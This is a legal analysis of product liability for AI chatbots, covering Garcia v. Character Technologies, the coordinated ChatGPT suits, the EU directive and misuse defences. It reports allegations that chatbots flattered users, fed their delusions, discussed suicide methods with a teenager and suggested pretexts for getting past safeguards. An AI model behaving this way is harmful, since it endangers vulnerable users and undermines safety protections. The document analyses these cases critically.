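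A provider can say that it offers a service, as an accountant does. Clients can sue an accountant for carelessness, but not under product liability law. Courts have often accepted this view of software and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, have traditionally hesitated to treat it as a product.

A provider can also say that its output is expression, like the contents of a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because the danger lay in the book's ideas, not in its paper and binding. But the judges distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They compared a chart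 to a compass and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

Like the encyclopedia, a chatbot that identifies mushrooms from photographs gives its user sentences to read. But it also resembles the compass, because nobody wrote those sentences in advance, and the company can test how often the system calls a poisonous mushroom edible, change it, and test it again. This process is much closer to improving an instrument than to correcting a book.

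Courts have split similarly over social media. One California judge dismissed a design claim against Meta in 2023 because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product", and Judge Kuhl reached the same result that year in the Los Angeles cases. In the federal cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked whether each challenged feature worked like a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. Her approach suits chatbots fairly well, since an age check is easier to classify than ChatGPT as a whole.

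Losing this dispute would not leave plaintiffs without a case, since the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google rested on negligence.

### Tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, the oldest in wide use, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They have a natural argument, because few people would expect a homework helper to assist in a teenager's suicide. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, described the same expectation. "We felt that our son is totally safe," he said, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

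However, people expect less safety as they read more about chatbots that encouraged delusions, so a chatbot could become less defective under the consumer expectations test merely because its dangers had become well known. People also have no settled expectations about technical matters, such as how many messages a chatbot should exchange with a distressed user before suggesting a break. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience.

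In more technical cases, California jurors weigh risk against utility. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost with it. Once the plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That rule could matter a great deal to OpenAI, which faces most of its private lawsuits in California and holds nearly all the evidence about how it tested its models.

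The Restatement (Third) puts more of the burden on the plaintiff, who must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. States differ on whether to require this proof. Florida's Supreme Court refused to in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the idea of an alternative design may not fit language models, because no programmer wrote the instruction that produced a particular sentence. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers do not know precisely why a model "chooses certain words over others". Amodei is right, but a plaintiff doesn't need to know why. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before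 anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and doctors could still measure whether it did. Researchers can also measure whether one version of a chatbot gives fewer dangerous replies than another. The *DelusionEval* tests did this for GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Aquilina and colleagues did it for models that checked for delusions before replying.

Plaintiffs also face two serious difficulties. First, an alternative design has to be reasonable as a whole. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, fed delusions less often but rarely discouraged self-harm. A plaintiff can't combine the best traits of several models without evidence that somebody could have built the combination. Second, the plaintiff has to connect the design to a particular injury. Once one reply differs, the rest of the conversation changes, and nobody can replay it with the same person. Tests on thousands of conversations can show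 that a safer design would have lowered the risk, but a jury still has to decide whether it would have prevented this user's injury.

### Weighing a safeguard in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the weighing works. Suppose that conversations with a chatbot contribute to 40 serious harms a year, each valued at $10 million, and that a new safeguard would cut the number to 10. The safeguard costs $5 million a year to run. It also wrongly blocks 200,000 harmless conversations, each costing the user $20 in lost time and help.

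If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the yearly harms without and with the safeguard, *v* is the value of avoiding one harm, *c* is the running cost, *n* is the number of wrongly blocked conversations and *w* is the loss from each, then the safeguard is worth having when

$$(h_0-h_1)\,v > c+n\,w$$

With these figures, the left side is 30 × $10 million, or $300 million. The right side is $5 million plus 200,000 × $20, or $9 million. A jury that accepted the numbers could easily find the chatbot defective without the safeguard.

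Now suppose that the safeguard would prevent only one serious harm every two years.

| | Prevents 30 harms a year | Prevents 1 harm every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from harms avoided | $300 million | $5 million |
| Running cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Loss from wrongly blocked conversations | $4 million | $4 million |
| Net result | $291 million gained | $4 million lost |

The cost is the same but now exceeds the gain, so leaving out the safeguard would be reasonable, even though somebody will eventually suffer a harm it would have prevented. The cost and the gain are equal at 0.9 harms a year.

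In the example with 30 harms prevented, the safeguard would pay for itself unless each blocked conversation were worth more than $1,475, so a provider would have to show much more than that $20 is too low. A better objection is that blocking can itself be dangerous. If one in every 20,000 blocked conversations would have kept somebody from serious harm, the safeguard would cause 10 such harms a year. It would still be clearly worthwhile where it prevents 30, but it would do far more harm than good where it prevents one every two years. A safeguard that ends every conversation about suicide may therefore be worse than one that keeps talking and directs the person to help.

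The calculation compares the chatbot with and without one safeguard. It leaves out ChatGPT's value to hundreds of millions of people, because most of them would keep that value if OpenAI added the safeguard. It also doesn't depend on who typed the first message.

Real juries rarely get numbers this clear, and the hardest to establish is probably how many harms a safeguard would prevent. A provider can count the conversations it blocked, but it seldom learns what happened to the people in them.

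### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because its maker did not warn people about a foreseeable danger. Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, which covers a wrong date or a false accusation. It doesn't cover the risk that months of intimate conversation might deepen a delusion or leave a teenager dependent on an imaginary companion.

The plaintiff has to show that a better warning would have changed what happened. Habib said, "If my son knew that there was a risk ..." A provider could question that claim, since many teenagers ignore warnings.

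Warnings also work worst for some of the people who most need protection. Someone who already believes a chatbot has revealed a secret mission may read a warning about delusions as part of a conspiracy. Under the Restatement (Third), a warning does not make up for the lack of a reasonably safe design, so a provider that could cheaply have built a safer system can't escape liability just by adding one. Warning parents is more promising because they can act before any harm occurs.

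### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important ruling on whether a chatbot counts as a product came in a suit by Megan Garcia of Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and one of them told him it loved him. He also used a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist.

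Garcia alleged that her son became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A real therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the *Game of Thrones* character and killed himself.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both had worked on an earlier language model. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025).

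Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products. She cited cases that rejected product claims over video games said to have inspired violence and over *Dungeons & Dragons*. But she also relied on a Florida case about a Lyft driver who hit someone after the app had allegedly distracted him. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the software, not any idea it conveyed.

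Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. Some of it concerned what the characters had said about sex and suicide, and the rest concerned the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering or saying "Uhm". She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

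That line is clear for age checks but blurry for mannerisms. A stutter that makes a character seem nervous is both a design choice and part of what the character says. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But almost anything a chatbot produces is possible only because of its design, so her reasoning could eventually turn every complaint about words into a complaint about design. A later court will probably have to decide how far that reasoning applies.

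The case also raised the question of how much users shape a chatbot's character. Users of Character.AI can create a character by writing a name, a description and a definition, and can invent personas for themselves. Garcia alleged that the company's programming and training data nonetheless shaped the characters more than users did. Conway had to accept that allegation for the moment, but she called the influence of a user's persona uncertain.

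The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide because Sewell had never been in their custody. Conway agreed that Garcia could not rely on custody, but found another basis for a duty under Florida law because the defendants, by releasing the app, had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control. She also let the failure-to-warn claim continue. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who never read a product's warnings generally cannot blame an inadequate one, and the defendants objected that Garcia had not said she usually read such warnings. Conway found no rule requiring her to say so in her complaint.

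Google also had to stay in the case. Garcia had alleged that it supplied technology and specialised computing for the app, and that its employees had warned about the dangers of such models. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, intentional infliction of emotional distress.

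In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. The parties settled in January 2026. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that this was before the court reached the merits, so no court has found that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. The same article describes it as an open question whether the chatbot was a product. Conway answered that question for the design claims, but only on Garcia's version of the facts, and no other court has to follow her. Goldman, who is sceptical of suits over online addiction, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

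### Whether a company can disown the words and still call them speech

Character Technologies mainly argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. A provider that makes this argument and also says that the output only reflected the user appears to contradict itself. The provider should be responsible for the output if the words are its own expression, and it is hard to see how a lawsuit over the user's words would violate the provider's freedom of speech.

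American courts allow defendants to raise inconsistent defences, so a provider may make both arguments in the same document. The arguments may even be compatible, since Character Technologies relied largely on its users' right to receive speech, whoever or whatever produced it. Conway quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's observation that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. She allowed the company to argue on its users' behalf, and compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men.

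On this theory, no one has to identify an author. A provider can deny writing the output and still argue that a court would wrong millions of readers by suppressing it. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, defended the readers' interest by describing AI as a pervasive tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge. The user may also be the speaker. If somebody has ChatGPT draft a leaflet against the mayor, the leaflet is the user's expression, and the government can't ban it merely because software chose some of the words. This argument doesn't extend to a chatbot character who tells a lonely boy that she loves him.

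But Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice* about whether any human makes an expressive choice about what to remove when a platform's owners give an AI model the job of removing "hateful" posts. Conway thought Character.AI's output was similar. The excuse that the chatbot only reflected the user relies on the company not having chosen the words, which also counts against treating the output as the company's own speech.

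Barrett's critics have a good point about readers. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that she got the question wrong. Someone who learns about tax law from a chatbot is receiving information, just like someone who learns it from a book. If the government could ban chatbots from criticising it because no human had composed each sentence, readers would clearly be worse off. Barrett asked whether a company had expressed itself, and the answer doesn't settle what its users have a right to read.

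But even if the output is speech, that doesn't settle who is liable for an unsafe design. A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice for telling them to take the wrong dose, even though the doctor only spoke. Garcia argued that several of the alleged defects had nothing to do with expression, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. For example, Character Technologies could have checked users' ages without changing what its chatbot told adults.

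The speech defence is stronger against a claim that the chatbot was too flattering or too human, because the company could fix that only by changing what the chatbot says. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* reports that a large number of cases support the argument in the company's motion to dismiss that courts reject claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led to suicide or murder. Those cases mostly involved songs, films and games, which their makers had finished before anyone was harmed. A chatbot composes its reply after a user has described his distress, so its provider, unlike a songwriter, has a chance to respond to that distress.

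As with feeds, the two arguments conflict when a provider claims the output as its *own* expression. It then has to emphasise how deliberately it shaped the model's voice and values, which is close to what a plaintiff has to prove about the design and would also undermine a Section 230 defence. A provider that relies only on its listeners' rights avoids this problem, but in a case like Garcia's, the listener died and his mother is suing.

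### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

California's courts may make the next important ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. In November 2025, plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle eight suits against OpenAI. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it.

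On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition for coordination and included four more suits (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The combined proceeding is officially named Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Coordination lets one judge decide questions that the cases share, while each family keeps its own claim. Murphy also froze the cases until a permanent judge took over, and OpenAI could not challenge the complaints during the freeze.

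In asking for coordination, the plaintiffs listed as defects ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms, its "heightened sycophancy", its tendency to prolong conversations and its constant availability. They also alleged that OpenAI had tested the system too little and failed to warn users. Constant availability is useful to most people, and it is hard to say what a reasonable alternative would be. Sycophancy is easier to call a defect, because OpenAI has shown that it can change how sycophantic ChatGPT is from one version to the next.

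OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, National Law Review reports. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs would lose their strict liability claims and could no longer rely on California's rule that a manufacturer must justify its design. They could still argue negligence. OpenAI's description is accurate but incomplete. People do use ChatGPT through an account, and OpenAI keeps changing it. But unlike an accountant, who exercises judgement for each client, OpenAI supplies the same model to everyone and doesn't know what it will reply to any of them. In that respect, a flaw in ChatGPT is like a design flaw in a car, which is present in every unit.

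By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and The San Francisco Focal still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question. There appears to have been no ruling on that question yet, and no judge in the proceeding has decided that ChatGPT was defective or caused a death.

The Habib suit, one of the newest, shows why the plaintiffs prefer to focus on design. It alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas unprompted. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times over three sessions. That count doesn't show who used the words first, and OpenAI could answer that a boy reading Stoic philosophy had raised the subject himself.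 The family may not need to win that argument for a design claim. It can instead ask why ChatGPT kept discussing death in philosophical terms with a 15-year-old who, according to the complaint, had asked whether he should kill himself.

State governments have avoided the question of whether a chatbot is a product. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. Consumer protection law can apply when a company misleads parents about its chatbot's safety, whether the chatbot is a product or a service. Florida sued on similar grounds in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

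### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has settled much of this dispute by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software in the definition of a product. According to its preamble, this covers AI systems and software that people use over the internet as a service. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT would therefore not help it in Europe. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. A substantial update can count as a new product, so a chatbot already in use before that date may come under the new rules later.

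Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider factors including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is meant for, and any ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A provider that knows many teenagers use its chatbot could hardly argue that no one could have foreseen a teenager confiding in it.

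The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This could help claimants, since nobody can replay a conversation, though the company may try to rebut the presumption.

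The most important rule for this excuse concerns injuries with more than one cause. If a defect and someone else's act together cause an injury, the company's liability to the victim stays the same. If the injured person was partly at fault, a court may reduce the damages or refuse them altogether. So a European provider could cite a user's conduct against a claim by that user, but not to reduce what it owes a stranger.

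European courts still have to separate software from information, which the preamble says is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of a few minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. If a chatbot invents the same advice, its provider will argue that the information was wrong, while the injured person will argue that the software was defective. The injured person seems to have the better argument, because the software generated the advice, but no court has decided the point under the new directive.

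The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so people whom chatbots have falsely accused of crimes would still have to rely on libel law.

### The proposed AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would also classify AI systems as products by statute. It would let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings. Courts would ask, among other things, whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill would restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, and it would let states pass stronger laws.

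The bill distinguishes the developer from a deployer, a business that offers somebody else's model to the public. A deployer could become liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The developer would then not be liable for another company's removal of a safeguard, but it would have no general defence on the grounds that a user typed the request.

Critics of such laws worry that small developers could not afford the lawsuits and that companies would release blander, less useful chatbots. Those drawbacks are real, although a court weighing risk against utility is supposed to consider them, as in the example with the blocked conversations. A more specific weakness is that defining chatbots as products in federal law would not remove whatever First Amendment protection their output has.

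Congress had not passed the AI LEAD Act by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties pressed in the autumn for makers as well as users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse.

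## Misuse as a defence when the user is the one harmed

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot's design was dangerous must still answer the excuse's fourth premise, that the user's choice removes the provider's responsibility. When the user is also the victim, the provider can raise that premise as several different legal defences. Lawyers often plead these together, although some defeat the whole claim and others only reduce the damages.

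### Four defences and a kitchen chair

Suppose a company sells a kitchen chair with a weak leg. A man stands on it to change a light bulb, the leg snaps and he breaks his wrist. He misused the chair, since chairs are for sitting on, but every furniture maker knows that people stand on them. This is foreseeable misuse, meaning use against a product's purpose or instructions that the manufacturer should have expected and designed for. It doesn't excuse the company. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it and that the jury should treat it as the sole cause of the harm.

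A superseding cause is a later act so independent or unexpected that the law stops holding the earlier actor liable. Suppose the leg comes off while the man is arguing with his brother, who picks it up and hits him with it. The defect contributed to the injury by giving the brother a weapon, but a court would almost certainly hold only the brother responsible.

If a man had been drinking when he climbed onto a chair with a weak leg, comparative fault would apply and would only reduce his damages, because the drink and the weak leg both contributed to his fall.

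Assumption of risk applies if he saw a crack in the leg, understood that it might snap and climbed up anyway. Courts once refused such a person any damages. California courts now usually treat his choice as another kind of fault that reduces the award. Assumption of risk can still defeat a claim completely if the danger is inherent in an activity, like a collision in a football game, or if an adult validly agreed beforehand not to sue.

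California's Supreme Court extended comparative fault to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Kirk Daly's Opel hit a metal divider, the door came open, and he fell out and died. His family blamed the door latch. General Motors had evidence that he was drunk and had not locked the door or fastened his seat belt. The court held that such carelessness could reduce the family's damages but would not automatically defeat the claim.

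In a hypothetical case with $10 million in damages and 30 percent user fault, the provider would pay $7 million under comparative fault. If the jury instead found that the same conduct by the user was a superseding cause, the provider would pay nothing.

The rules also differ between states. In California, a user who was 60 percent at fault for $10 million in damages would still get $4 million. In Florida, since 2023, a negligence plaintiff who is more than half at fault generally gets nothing.

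### When the user's act is the danger to guard against

Medicine bottles have child-resistant caps. If a badly made cap comes off too easily and a toddler swallows the pills, the manufacturer can't escape liability by pointing out that the toddler opened the bottle, because the cap was supposed to prevent that.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts applies this reasoning to acts by other people, including crimes. If someone's conduct is negligent partly because another person might act in a certain way, that act does not relieve the negligent person of liability. The Restatement (Third) states the point more generally, limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

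This creates a serious difficulty for the superseding-cause defence in chatbot cases. A plaintiff who claims that a provider negligently released a system without adequate protection for suicidal users has to show that a reasonable provider would have expected such users and taken precautions. A jury that agrees has already rejected most of the case for calling a user's suicide unforeseeable.

The defence can still work when the user suffers a different kind of harm from the one that made the design negligent. Suppose a chatbot's only defect is that it invents legal citations. A user relies on them, loses a lawsuit and kills himself. The defect contributed to his death, but the risk of suicide is not what makes inventing citations negligent.

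A provider can also describe the event more narrowly. It can easily foresee that a teenager in distress will confide in a chatbot, but less easily that one will get past dozens of warnings by giving false reasons for his questions. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general type of harm, not the exact sequence of events, which favours plaintiffs. But an elaborate and skilful evasion of a strong safeguard might count as a different type of event. The strength of the safeguard would then matter a great deal, because people routinely get past weak ones.

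### How the law on suicide changed

For a long time, courts treated suicide as a free and usually wrongful act that broke the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger left badly injured and mentally disturbed by a train collision killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court rejected his family's claim because it considered his own act, not the railway's negligence, the proximate cause of his death.

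Courts made exceptions to the rule that suicide is an independent cause. These covered people too mentally ill to control what they did, and hospitals and jails that had the person in their custody. A California appeals court stated a version of the first exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). It said that a negligent person may be liable if the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but that the suicide is an independent cause if the victim understood the act and could have refrained from it. The court applied a stricter rule to people who had intentionally caused severe distress.

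Under this distinction, a jury must decide whether a dead person could have resisted, which is very hard to prove either way. Some courts have since dropped the distinction. In *Kivland v. Columbia Orthopaedic Group* (2011), a man shot himself after spinal surgery left him paralysed and in severe pain. Missouri's Supreme Court held that his family did not have to prove he was insane and could instead show that his suicide was a natural and probable consequence of the alleged malpractice.

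The change is incomplete, and a provider sued in California could still cite *Tate* against a negligence claim. It could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), which concerned a young man who killed himself after counselling from his pastors. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to prevent his suicide, even if they could foresee it, because they were not therapists and did not have him in their care.

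*Nally* helps a provider whose chatbot failed to rescue somebody. It helps much less if the chatbot made the danger worse, because the general duty not to injure people through carelessness applies to non-therapists too. Much of the dispute over Adam Raine's death is about which of these the chatbot did.

### What the Raines allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 and later expanded their allegations in a *First Amended Complaint*. They claim strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as unfair competition and wrongful death. They also bring a survival action, which covers claims their son could have made if he had lived. They want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

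According to Adam's parents, he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Within months he was telling it about his anxiety and feeling that life was meaningless. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. His parents say it discussed suicide methods with him from January 2025, continued after he showed it evidence of earlier attempts, and offered to draft a suicide note.

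They also quote an exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that somebody would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. If the quotation is accurate and fairly represents the conversation, this is the hardest part of the case for the excuse to explain, because Adam had proposed something that might have brought help, and ChatGPT argued against it instead of reflecting what he had typed.

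The parents allege that their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. OpenAI's moderation software reportedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but no system ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The family argues that because ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material, OpenAI could have built a similar barrier for suicide. They also accuse the company of weakening its rules on self-harm before Adam died.

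The complaint repeatedly describes Adam's use as "reasonably foreseeable". That wording is there to meet the misuse defence in advance.

### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI denied the allegations in general and raised defences including lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people. It also said that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people around him ignored his cries for help, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

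OpenAI blamed the teenager's "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company cited its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18, prohibited use for suicide or self-harm and banned users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release.

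The claim that Adam's use was *unforeseeable* is the weakest of these. Forbidding a use may show that a user was at fault, but a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. OpenAI had also written rules for how the model should respond to suicidal users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) bans the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm, but that version took effect six months after Adam died. OpenAI would therefore have to rely on the earlier wording, which also told people not to use the service to harm themselves.

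OpenAI's argument about circumvention is stronger. If Adam deliberately gave false reasons to get answers that ChatGPT had refused him, his choices contributed to what he received. His parents reply that the safeguards were easy to get past with harmless-sounding explanations. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT gave him the idea for one of these explanations. If so, OpenAI would be blaming him for following its own system's suggestion.

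The referrals help both sides. ChatGPT suggested that he seek help more than 100 times, which is evidence that it did not simply encourage him, and a jury could reasonably count this in OpenAI's favour. It is also evidence that the system detected a serious danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. Comparing the referrals with the 377 flagged messages would not show how often ChatGPT failed to respond, because one referral may have answered several messages or none of the flagged ones. A jury would need to read the full transcripts in order.

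Under an old rule, an unusually vulnerable victim can still recover damages, so Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts does not by itself defeat his family's claim. But the family has to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death. If the evidence showed that he would have died at about the same time without it, OpenAI would have a full defence. His history makes that more plausible but does not prove it, since most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide.

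The argument that other people failed the user is also limited. Under California law, a jury can assign fault only to someone who broke a legal duty, and friends generally have no duty to prevent a suicide. Parents do have duties to their children, so OpenAI would be asking jurors to blame the people suing it, who say that nobody warned them about the product and that they could not see the conversations.

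The family cites figures that OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time when testers used single questions, but 73.5 percent of the time in longer conversations. The family says OpenAI apparently relied on the easier single-question test before release. The 2025 figures don't prove what the company knew in 2024, but the maker of a conversational product could be expected to test it on more than single questions.

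Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI had ignored the most damaging facts and offered "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life". In August 2026 the judge in the coordinated California cases was still approving the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on any of OpenAI's defences to the Raines' claims by early December.

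### Minors, adults in crisis and adults with delusions

A user's age affects almost every defence. California law compares a child's conduct with what a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience would do. A 16-year-old can be at fault under that standard, but less readily than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. Assumption of risk is even harder to prove, because the user must have understood the particular danger. A teenager may know that a chatbot makes mistakes without realising that months of confiding in it could draw him away from his family.

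The rule requiring parental consent is also a weak basis for a misuse defence. It shows that OpenAI expected some users to be under 18. If the company did not check whether a parent had agreed, it left teenagers to enforce a rule they had a reason to ignore.

Providers have a stronger defence when the user is an adult. An adult can ordinarily decide what to read and discuss, and may have clearly understood and rejected repeated offers of help. If the model gave accurate general information and tried to discourage him, a jury could assign him much of the fault or find no defect.

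But suicide is hard to treat as the user's fault. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a psychiatric patient had jumped from a hospital window. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let the hospital reduce her damages for her own carelessness, because its duty was to prevent that kind of act. The reasoning matches the example of the medicine bottle, but it doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot provider, which can't lock a window or watch a user overnight. A provider's duty probably extends only to what its system can do, such as stopping harmful replies and directing the user to help.

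Injured adults who survive can testify about what they understood and why they kept using the system. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reported on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he tried to kill himself. His testimony may help him, but OpenAI can also question him about any warnings he ignored.

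Delusions undermine defences that depend on the user's understanding of the risk. A person who thinks a chatbot is exposing a real conspiracy has not knowingly accepted the risk that it will make him psychotic. Courts disagree about how far mental illness should reduce a plaintiff's share of fault, but many consider what the person was capable of.

The provider's best argument in these cases is that it could not tell what the user's situation was. Someone who says that his family is spying on him may be ill, writing a novel or telling the truth. That uncertainty is a good reason not to call the police after one message, but it doesn't justify the chatbot in assuring him that he is right.

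Crises and delusions are also foreseeable in a large user base, even if rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates came after the deaths of Raine and Soelberg, so they can't show what OpenAI knew beforehand, but they make it very difficult to call similar cases unforeseeable now.

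### The two Soelberg suits

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, so a court has to apply these defences to him twice, as a killer and as a victim. Emily Lyons, who administers his estate, alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that somebody had implanted computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, she says it ultimately convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. First County Bank, the executor of his mother's estate, alleges that the chatbot accepted "every seed" of his delusions and built an imagined world from them.

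That metaphor implies that the first ideas were his. Both estates object to what ChatGPT allegedly added and to how it used its memory of earlier conversations. If the transcripts support these allegations, ChatGPT helped form Soelberg's later beliefs, and his decisions depended on it more than the fourth premise allows. If they show that he had fully formed the belief about his mother before mentioning it to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have a stronger defence on causation.

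Judge Richard Seeborg let the two suits proceed in parallel because the deaths raise different questions. As Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains, a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and knowing that users might harm themselves is different from knowing that they might attack someone else. A jury could therefore find that the suicide was foreseeable but the killing was not, or hold OpenAI partly responsible for both.

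In the suit over Soelberg's own death, his conduct could reduce what his estate receives. OpenAI might also invoke a rule that bars people in some states from recovering damages for the consequences of their own serious crimes. Connecticut, where he lived, applied such a rule in 2014 to a man who blamed his therapist for the legal trouble he faced after viewing child pornography. The rule fits Soelberg's case less well if he was too deluded to be criminally responsible, and his suicide was not a crime against anyone.

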